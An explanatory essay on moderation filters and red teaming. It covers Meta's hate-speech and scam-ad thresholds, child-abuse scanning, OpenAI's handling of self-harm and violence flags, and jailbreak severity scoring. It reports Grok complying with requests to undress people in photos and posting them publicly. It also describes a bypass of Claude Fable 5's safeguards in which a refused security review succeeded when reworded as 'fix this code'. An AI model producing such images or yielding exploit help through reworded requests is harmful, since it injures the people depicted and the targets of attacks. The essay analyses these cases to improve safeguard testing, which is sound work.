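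According to Fox Business's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, Facebook cut the time that reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made its AI look more successful in public statistics than it was.

Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2020 that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) recounts. Facebook's internal estimates put its miss rate above 95%, but a listener could easily have taken the 94% figure to mean a miss rate of 6%.

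Facebook's reply made a better case than its 97% statistic. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) conceded that the statistic "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued for judging the company by prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content. The prevalence of hate speech was 0.05% and had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters. Facebook also required high confidence before removing posts automatically, to protect people who were describing or condemning hate speech, and showed doubtful posts to fewer people instead of deleting them.

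Prevalence is a reasonable measure of the harm that remains, and the low removal figures ignore whatever Facebook achieved by limiting a post's reach. But prevalence can't replace a miss rate. If the filter only removes posts, prevalence is roughly the share of content that is harmful multiplied by the filter's miss rate. A prevalence of 0.05% could mean that hate speech makes up 0.1% of content and the filter misses half of it, or that it makes up about half that share and the filter misses 95%. The second filter would offer almost no protection if hate speech suddenly became more common. If an AI company publishes only the share of its chatbot's replies that are harmful, readers can't tell how much its filter misses either.

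### Meta's retreat from automated removal

In January 2025, Meta, Facebook's parent company, decided that its filters were blocking too much. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimates that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta continued to search automatically for illegal and very serious material, but began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations.

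Meta removed 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Removals for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Meta had also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, so some of the posts it stopped removing no longer counted as violations.

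Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. A company can reduce its mistakes by filtering more accurately or by removing fewer posts. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts and 85% of the removals are correct, which leaves 150 mistakes. If it halves the number of removals and raises precision to 91%, it makes 45 mistakes, a 70% drop that comes mostly from removing fewer posts. Correct removals also fall from 850 to 455, so 395 harmful posts stay up that the old system would have removed.

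The 91% is close to what Meta now reports. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave its first worldwide precision figures, over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. If the December estimate of 80% to 90% is comparable, precision has improved, though the gain could be small or large. Meta acknowledges that the people who label the samples make mistakes and that the measure does not yet cover every kind of enforcement.

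Even good precision leaves many people wrongly censored on a service as large as Meta's. Meta says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produce each quarter, which allows up to 100 million mistakes per 100 billion items. Accuracy can also change suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

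It is harder to tell whether more harm reached users. Meta reports that prevalence stayed about the same in most categories but rose in a few during the third quarter of 2025, including bullying on Facebook and violent content on both services. Meta attributes the increases largely to new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. That may well be correct, but then the figures from before and after the change are not strictly comparable, and outsiders have little other evidence about what the filters miss.

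Better detection eased the trade-off in at least one category. Meta used large language models to close gaps in enforcement, which reduced nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, while overall precision stayed at about 91%.

A red team can measure how many harmful posts get through at each threshold, but the right threshold also depends on how the company weighs a wrongly deleted post against a harmful one that stays up.

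### How certain Meta had to be about a scammer

Meta weighed advertising fraud against its own revenue, according to a prize-winning Reuters investigation based on internal documents and reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Reuters reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud. Meta charged more to advertisers who scored lower but still looked like scammers, a practice called "penalty bids" in the documents.

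At 95% certainty there are 19 fraudsters for every honest advertiser, so by setting its bar there, Meta was acting as if wrongly banning one honest advertiser was as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. If its scores were accurate, 800 of every 1,000 advertisers who scored 80% were fraudsters, and all 1,000 could keep advertising.

These two costs fall on different parties. Meta loses revenue when it bans an honest advertiser, but when it runs a scam ad, it earns revenue and the victims bear the loss. According to one document, Meta's services showed users an estimated 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and these ads brought in about $7 billion a year. According to another, the team that vetted advertisers was told not to take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of 2025, about $135 million. Meta did not block small advertisers until they had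 been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some bigger spenders accumulated more than 500 strikes.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He described the 0.15% as a revenue projection rather than a hard limit, and said tests of penalty bids had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. A milder response is sensible in principle when detection is less certain, but charging the advertiser more does not protect the people who still see the ad. Meta could have held suspected advertisers' ads until they proved their identity, which would have delayed honest businesses without closing their accounts.

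Reports from users fared worse than automated alarms. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%, leaving about 4,000 a week that got a proper response. Twice as many valid reports would have raised that number to 8,000 at the same failure rate, while meeting the staff's modest goal of wrongly dismissing no more than 75% would have raised it to at least 25,000.

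In one case Reuters describes, hackers took over the account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about it. By the time Meta took the account down, one former colleague had lost C$40,000 and at least four others had lost money.

Some scams stayed up because they didn't break Meta's rules. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% violated its policies. The rest, which included ads for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A classifier that applied those policies perfectly would have passed more than 100 of the 146, and so would a red team that judged its results by the same policies.

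Meta could reduce the fraud when it tried. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure.

Meta says it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Like the 97% figure for hate speech, the 92% figure does not measure how much Meta missed.

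### Missing languages and exempt users

Facebook's internal documents showed that its moderation was much weaker in some languages than in others. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes this to a shortage of moderators who spoke local languages and understood the context. According to one record quoted by CBS News, many of the posts comparing Muslims to pigs and dogs went unflagged because of "our lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers".

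User reports could have made up for a missing classifier, but only if someone acted on them. According to another internal document, described by The Federal, action on Bengali hate speech had fallen off almost completely since March 2020, even though users were reporting more of it.

The National (2021), citing Politico, reported that Facebook's Arabic filters failed to detect terrorist content and wrongly deleted non-violent content 77% of the time. If this means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, precision was 23%. Changing the threshold could not have fixed both problems, so Facebook needed a better Arabic classifier or more reviewers who could read Arabic.

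The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation separately for each official EU language. This should make it harder to hide a bad result in, say, Latvian behind a good average. It would not have exposed the failures in Hindi, Bengali or Arabic, because none of them is an official EU language.

Coverage also depended on who was posting. Facebook's XCheck programme shielded prominent users from most enforcement until someone reviewed their posts. An internal report from 2020 found that Facebook reviewed less than 10% of this material, so these users could break the rules "without any consequences". The company said the extra step was meant to make enforcement more accurate where content needed more understanding. A tester with an ordinary account would never have encountered the exemption.

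### Scanning for child abuse material

Matching known files can be precise even when harm is extremely rare. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as child sexual abuse material, fewer than three in a million. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) reports false positive rates as low as one in 50 billion for some tools. At that rate, scanning 9.6 billion items would probably produce no false alarms, whereas a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.05% of them would produce 4.8 million.

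But the error rates that companies report to the Commission measure different things:

| Company | Error rate for 2024 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | Flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items acted on |
| Yubo | 13% | Flagged cases on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | Successful appeals, as a share of appeals (none of none) |
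| Microsoft | Not given | Not enough data to calculate a rate |

Google's rate is for matching known files. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, was looking for new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult manipulates a child for sexual purposes. A list of known files can't detect either, so Yubo's higher error rate is unsurprising.

Meta's 0.12% error rate is the least informative of the three because it is accurate only if every decision that nobody appealed was correct. Users appealed only about 5% of Meta's decisions, and Meta reversed 2.3% of those it reconsidered. If mistakes were equally common among the unappealed decisions, the error rate would be 2.3%, about 19 times as high. The true rate is probably between the two, because people wrongly accused of such a serious crime have a strong reason to appeal, but some may not dare to or know how.

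Even a correct alarm may be of little use to the police. In 2024, German federal police received 205,728 tips from the US clearing house that collects reports from technology companies. They classed 106,353 of them (52%) as criminally relevant under German law, according to figures from the Bundestag. heise online's *Sexual abuse* adds that the federal police ultimately passed cases to state authorities 16,000 times, and that the volume of reports already overwhelmed their staff. The detectors may have been right about the other tips, since companies report under American law and their own policies, and several tips may concern the same person, but the police still have to sort through all of them.

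Investigations of flagged material sometimes fall years behind. In 2023, Sweden ran a national operation to deal with unprioritised tips, some dating back to 2018. An abuser could have remained free for five years after a filter correctly identified the evidence.

A drop in reports isn't necessarily good news either. Reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. The clearing house attributes the decline partly to end-to-end encryption, which prevents companies from reading messages, and to companies that stopped looking. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that German police were still receiving over 10,000 tips a month in June 2026, after the EU law permitting voluntary scanning had expired.

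### Grok's edited photographs

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by its sister company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of sexualised included images of people in swimwear, so the estimate is not a count of illegal images. Elon Musk, who controls both companies, said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok.

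X first restricted image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make such images, but subscribers still could. Several days later, in mid-January 2026, X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

Red teaming would have found this failure within minutes, because users could get the images without a jailbreak and the images were easy to recognise. An output filter could have recognised and blocked many of them too. The harm was already familiar from "nudify" apps. Meta alone removed over 344,000 ads for these apps between November 2025 and January 2026. Most likely, xAI either had not tested for such requests or had decided to allow more of them than the public would accept. A longer search or a more accurate classifier would not have helped much until the company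 decided to block the images.

### When the alarm is about a person

In the cases so far, companies could at least have removed a post or an image. But when the main danger is to the user, or to someone the user might attack, blocking a reply does little to reduce it.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone who could help.

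OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its reply to the court, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that the complaint quoted his chats without context. On the day the family sued, OpenAI had acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

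If the complaint's figures are right, the main problem was a failure to act on the flags rather than a failure to detect the messages. A single flagged message might come from a student discussing a novel, but that would hardly explain hundreds of flags on one account at a rising rate. Acting on them would have required counting flags over months and deciding what to do when they reached some total. Withholding replies alone could have made things worse by leaving a person in distress with no answer. OpenAI later introduced parental controls that can notify parents when a teenager appears to be in acute distress.

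The other case concerned danger to other people. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated tools had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June for descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the attack.

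OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It also argued that reporting people too readily can cause harm, which is a legitimate concern because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. One terrible outcome can't show that the threshold was wrong, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar accounts it had reviewed that led to no violence. Still, staff had already examined this account closely enough to disagree about it, so the decision no longer depended on whether to trust a classifier. OpenAI later relaxed its criteria and told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account under the new ones.

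The ban also failed, because the attacker opened another ChatGPT account afterward and OpenAI discovered it only after the shooting. This failure is easier to judge than where to set the threshold for calling the police, since a ban accomplishes little if the user can immediately return.

A ban can also come after the user has the answer, as in GAO's tests. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* describes hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. OpenAI banned the accounts, but experts who examined some of the conversations judged the information in them dangerously accurate.

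### How far the comparison goes

Because its own model writes the harmful text, an AI company can filter a reply before anyone sees it, which gives it a large advantage over a social network. Facebook could check uploaded copies of the Christchurch video before showing them, but not the live broadcast, which people were watching as it happened. An AI company can also retrain its model when it finds a weakness, which a social network can't do with its users. Social media's record therefore understates how well an AI company could filter dangerous recipes or malicious code.

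The advantage shrinks when the model publishes directly to a network, as Grok did, or takes actions that a company can't easily reverse. It disappears when the alarm is about what the user may do next.

AI companies also lack the reports from bystanders that social media platforms use as a layer of moderation. On Facebook, a stranger who sees a hateful post can report it, but a private chat usually has only one human reader, who may have asked for the harmful answer and so have no reason to report it.

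Companies that sell access to AI models face similar business pressure. They lose customers when their filters block harmless work, while other people suffer much of the harm when the filters miss something. Meta's 95% bar shows how far this pressure can move a threshold when a company profits from the traffic it is supposed to block. There is no public evidence that an AI company has set a revenue limit on its safety filters. But outsiders learned of Meta's limit only from leaked documents, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

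AI companies' filters will probably also cover some languages worse than others, although the companies can find these gaps more easily. They can use a model to translate a set of harmful requests into Bengali, run the filter on the translations and have fluent speakers check the results. Facebook could have tested its classifiers with translated posts in 2020, but it didn't need a test to find out that it had no Bengali classifier.

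### Testing the response

Red teaming the model could have exposed that Grok would undress people in images and that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations. It could not have revealed that a user can collect hundreds of flags without anyone intervening, that a banned user can return, or that a company rejects most valid reports. These failures happen after the point where a tester usually stops, which is when the model gives a harmful reply or the filter blocks it.

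A company has to test its staff and procedures along with its software to find these failures. It could create accounts that hold realistic conversations, without telling reviewers which are staged, and record whether each alarm reaches a person, how long this takes and what the person does. Testers could also try to open a second account after a ban, or report a staged scam and wait for an answer. If 300 staged alarms all received the right response, the rule of three would support a failure rate below 1% for alarms of that kind.

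Reviewing more of the flagged accounts can help more than improving the detector. Suppose a filter recognises 90% of dangerous accounts, reviewers examine half of those, and half of the examined cases lead to effective action. The company then deals with 22.5% of the dangerous accounts. Raising detection to 99% increases that to just under 25%, while reviewing every flagged account with the original detector increases it to 45%.

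Staged tests take reviewers away from real emergencies, and a company can't send invented threats to the police unless the police have agreed to take part. They also show only whether staff followed the company's rules, and by OpenAI's account, staff did follow them in the Tumbler Ridge case. Someone would have had to question the referral threshold itself, for example by giving outside specialists in violence past cases with the outcomes removed and asking which ones they would have reported.

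## What happened when Claude Fable 5's filter was bypassed?

Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's filter before Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon still got past it within days. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone until 1 July.

### The testing before launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The most important of these safeguards were the classifiers that send risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

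The US government, the UK's AISI, private companies and Anthropic's own staff all attacked the system before its release. Anthropic reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent Fable single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading detection. Fable complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

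Searchers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, this suggests that similar searchers would find fewer than about one every 330 hours. The result can't be used to estimate how often they would find smaller gaps in the filter.

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a bypass, posting screenshots of Fable apparently giving useful information about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers. It added that some of the outputs did not come from Fable and that the rest contained only general, public information. Any answer Pliny received from Fable had also got past the classifiers, so Anthropic's defence depends on those answers having been harmless.

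### "Fix this code"

The Amazon researchers tested Fable on open-source programs with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had been privately shown the paper by Anthropic, describes the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. When the researchers asked Fable to review the code for security issues, it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and that worked. They took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

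Anyone can find the flaw by comparing the code before and after a repair. A script that tests the repair often has to trigger the flaw in the old version, which may be why Anthropic describes one of the results as code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The classifiers had blocked a direct request for information that Fable would reveal while doing an ordinary programming task. Moussouris argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

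The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reportedly reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

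### How serious was it?

Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models, and several of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, an attacker with Amazon's results would have gained only what they could already get from other models, and taking Fable offline did not remove the danger.

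But Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find. Their test can't show whether "fix this code" would also lead Fable to repair flaws that only a model of its ability can find. Anthropic most wanted to keep the ability to find such flaws from attackers. Testing this would require making the same request about code whose flaws the weaker models miss.

In a later post, Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable's classifiers should block, so by Anthropic's own rules the filter failed in this one case. Anthropic could still reasonably call the result minor, because so many other models would have written the same code.

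Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They pointed out that other models could reproduce the findings, and that security workers had joked about Fable's guardrails since launch day because they blocked so much basic defensive work. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon paper, so the letter is good evidence that defenders valued the model but weaker evidence about the bypass. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that export restrictions on AI models might sometimes be justified, but criticised the lack of clear rules and consistent standards.

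The government published little of its reasoning, so its side is harder to judge. The best argument for its concern may be how easily the researchers succeeded. If three ordinary words got past the filter within days, a foreign intelligence service with months to work might find something worse. That would justify more testing, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw the model. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently prevent every jailbreak. If so, a rule requiring a recall after any bypass would take every leading model off the market.

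According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is the government's AI testing body and belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. Its praise covers the version that Amazon had bypassed, so it must refer to how well the safeguards block access to dangerous abilities rather than to whether anyone can get past them at all.

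### The safety margin

The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 by how dangerous they look, and requests that score 70 or higher are harmful. If the filter blocks everything from 70 up, an attacker can get a harmful request through by rewording it so that it scores ten points lower. If the filter blocks everything from 40 up, the same rewording only helps harmless requests that would have scored between 40 and 50. To get a harmful request through, the attacker has to lower its score by more than 30 points, the width of the margin.

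A margin helps only against tricks that change the score a little. If an attacker can hide a request in a cipher so that it scores 5 instead of 90, even a wide margin won't catch the request. The margin also has to be in the right place, and people can disagree about where harm begins. Anthropic saw finding ordinary vulnerabilities as routine defensive work, while the government evidently took it more seriously.

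A wide margin also gives people more harmless bypasses to find. In the example, after the threshold is lowered to 40, getting an answer to a request in the 40–70 range counts as a jailbreak, even though the filter would previously have allowed that request. A company that blocks more cautiously can therefore end up with more reported jailbreaks.

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how far they reach:

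- A minor jailbreak gets an answer that lies inside the safety margin or, sometimes, in ambiguous territory just beyond it.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, such as writing one kind of exploit, but little else.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours with the same technique.

Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. A narrow jailbreak is of limited use to an attacker because a serious cyberattack usually requires several different kinds of help, but it may be enough for someone who needs help with only one difficult step.

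### A scale for jailbreaks

Software companies have long had a common system for rating the severity of ordinary security flaws, but AI companies had none for jailbreaks. After the ban, Anthropic published a draft that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four criteria determine the level:

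| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches or greatly speeds up expert work |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

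The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if an otherwise narrow technique uncovered a severe new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to stop the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria, even if it is easy or well known. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same model behaviour would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw and the jailbreak would no longer help an attacker.

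By this standard, the Amazon technique would probably rate CJS-0. "Fix this code" would score high for discoverability, but a bypass does no extra damage if the attacker could have got the same answer elsewhere.

This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, but it has a weakness as a rule for a whole industry. If one company's model freely gives dangerous help, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a competitor's model scores zero, so each company can cite the others as a reason not to fix its own model. The score also depends on what the testers tried, so a technique tested only on easy flaws may look less serious than it is.

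### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's published commitments include giving the government early access to some new models and their safeguards, and telling it quickly about significant jailbreaks. The company also opened a programme for outside researchers to report possible jailbreaks and began creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

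The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker would need. Because the classifier was trained specifically to block that technique, the 99% figure doesn't estimate how often the filter would catch a new one, or even a sufficiently different way of asking for a repair.

The original classifiers had let the requests through, so someone had to try them and judge the answers to find the gap. Testing before launch apparently hadn't led Anthropic to close it, possibly because the testers were mainly looking for broad jailbreaks and obvious attacks rather than ordinary programming requests like "fix this code."

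It is less clear that the repair prevented much harm. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, blocking the technique in Fable protected few people, while programmers got more false alarms. Moussouris continued to object after the model's return, writing that "trigger-happy guardrails" were holding back defenders while their adversaries kept working.

The original filter helped limit the damage. Amazon's researchers bypassed it, but the output they obtained was no better than that of models without such strict safeguards. Anthropic had designed the margin for this outcome, but Amazon's choice of test code makes the result less conclusive.

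### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the new model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Fable 5 had refused essentially the same request in Amazon's tests. The filter still reroutes requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks on a client's systems) or find flaws in compiled programs.

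Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company's cybersecurity safeguards now intervene about 60% less often per session in its coding tool, Claude Code. It also describes this as a 60% reduction in false positives. Part of the drop comes from allowing work that the filter was previously meant to block, so the classifiers' accuracy may have improved by less than 60%.

Two outside organisations and the security company Gray Swan tested the new safeguards. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. This differs from the earlier claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and it does not rule out jailbreaks one severity level down, at CJS-3.

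Smaller bypasses certainly exist. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used automated attacks to try to get three Claude models to fulfil 7,826 harmful requests. One attack searched through many rewordings, while the other made a single persuasive appeal. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges found the answer harmful:

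| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success rate, persuasion only | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success rate, cybersecurity requests | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 overall, but the comparison is not entirely fair because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, and Fable 5 gave no reply to nearly half of the attempts. The study also did not model the filters and monitoring of a full production system. Many of the successful attacks concerned subjects outside the classifiers' main areas, such as psychological manipulation, and the judges did not assess whether an answer went beyond what other tools could provide.

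In cybersecurity, the attacks succeeded 4 times against Fable 5, 17 times against Fable 5.1 and 134 times against Opus 4.8, out of roughly 1,450 attempts on each. Yet Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable's filter reroutes. Rerouting therefore protects people mainly because Opus is less capable, and Anthropic will need to check that this protection is still enough whenever it chooses a stronger model to answer rerouted requests.

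Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. It also announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it had expanded the programmes through which security and biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos.

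## How should effort be divided between filtering and searching?

Amazon's researchers found a gap in Fable 5's filter that its alarms could not have revealed, because the filter had let their requests through. Once a filter is running, a search still has four jobs:

1. Measure how much the filter misses.
2. Supply examples for training it.
3. Find kinds of failure that nobody has defined.
4. Check that updates have not reopened old gaps.

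The filter's own logs can do some of this work, so a developer should first establish what the logs leave undone.

### What the logs contain

A filter's alarm log contains only the exchanges it flagged. Staff can read them to measure precision and collect false alarms for retraining, and a burst of blocked requests may show what attackers are trying. But if the filter blocks 900 harmful exchanges in a month, the log looks the same whether the filter missed ten others or 10,000.

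A log of all traffic contains the failures the filter missed, but they aren't labeled, so someone has to check the exchanges again with a different judge. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes doing this with more powerful classifiers, which can take longer because no user is waiting for the result.

A second judge can also help estimate how many harmful exchanges both judges missed. Suppose the filter catches 900 harmful exchanges and a slower classifier catches 800, with 760 caught by both. The slower classifier caught 84% of the filter's 900. If it also caught 84% of the exchanges the filter missed, then the 40 it found there are part of a total of about 47. Both judges therefore missed about 7, and the filter's miss rate is about 5%. If the two tend to miss the same exchanges, the true miss rate is higher.

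| Job | What logs can supply | What still takes a search |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring misses | Misses in past traffic, once another judge rechecks it | Misses against attacks that no user has tried |
| Training examples | False alarms, blocked attacks and misses found later | Successful attacks, before users discover them |
| Undefined failures | Conversations and complaints to read | Tests of situations that have not yet come up |
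| Checking updates | Old attacks to replay | Gaps that the update itself opened |

Replaying old attacks takes the least effort of these jobs, because a program can run thousands of them against each new version. The developer should also replay harmless requests, since retraining can increase false alarms.

### A stopping rule

Another hour of searching is worthwhile if:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the hour finds a new serious failure, c is the cost of the hour, and L is the loss that repairing the failure would avert, minus the cost of the repair, including any extra false alarms it causes.

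The chance p usually falls as testers make the easy discoveries. It can rise again when the developer changes the model or the filter, or brings in testers with different skills, so a decision to stop searching holds only until the next such change.

An hour is too short a unit for planning searches of difficult targets. The four people who answered all eight questions in Anthropic's public challenge each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Their chance of success in the first hour was close to zero, so a developer applying the rule hour by hour would never have started. It makes more sense to compare the cost and likely result of a 50-hour or 100-hour block.

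### A children's story app

An app that writes bedtime stories might use a filter to check each story for cruelty, gore and sexual content, and write another if the filter blocks one. Testers would look for kinds of request, such as asking for a story about a sick pet, that repeatedly get unsuitable stories past the filter.

Suppose each such failure would otherwise produce 20 unsuitable stories a month for a year, and each story costs $50 in refunds, lost subscriptions and distress. Repairing one failure then saves $12,000. If a tester costs $60 an hour, the company should keep searching until the chance of finding another one in an hour falls below 0.5%.

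If the chance starts at 20% and halves with every 20 hours of work, it reaches 0.5% after about 106 hours. By then the company has spent about $6,400 and found five or six failures that would have cost it about $67,000 in total.

A company can use the same arithmetic to divide a limited budget between searching and filtering. Suppose a better classifier costs $1,000 a month and stops 40 unsuitable stories, which is worth $2,000, or $2 for every dollar spent. An hour of searching returns more per dollar until p falls to 1%, after about 86 hours. A company that can't afford both should therefore search for the first 86 hours and then buy the classifier. The search can end earlier if the classifier would prevent some of the remaining failures.

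After that, reading a random sample of released stories and following up on parents' complaints would probably be enough until the company changes the model or adds a language.

### A model with dangerous biological knowledge

Now suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and specialists charge $500 an hour to look for a universal jailbreak. Assume that an attack would cause $100 billion of damage and that leaving one such jailbreak unfixed adds one in 100,000 to the chance of an attack. Then L is $1 million, and the search is worthwhile until p falls below 0.05% an hour.

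If the specialists search for 1,000 hours and find nothing, then by the rule of three, p could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, each further hour would avert $3,000 of expected damage, six times what it costs. Lowering the upper limit to 0.05% takes about 6,000 hours without a discovery and costs $3 million.

Using the upper limit is deliberately cautious, because the real chance may be far lower. This caution is easier to justify here than for the story app, where stopping too early costs about $12,000 for each missed failure.

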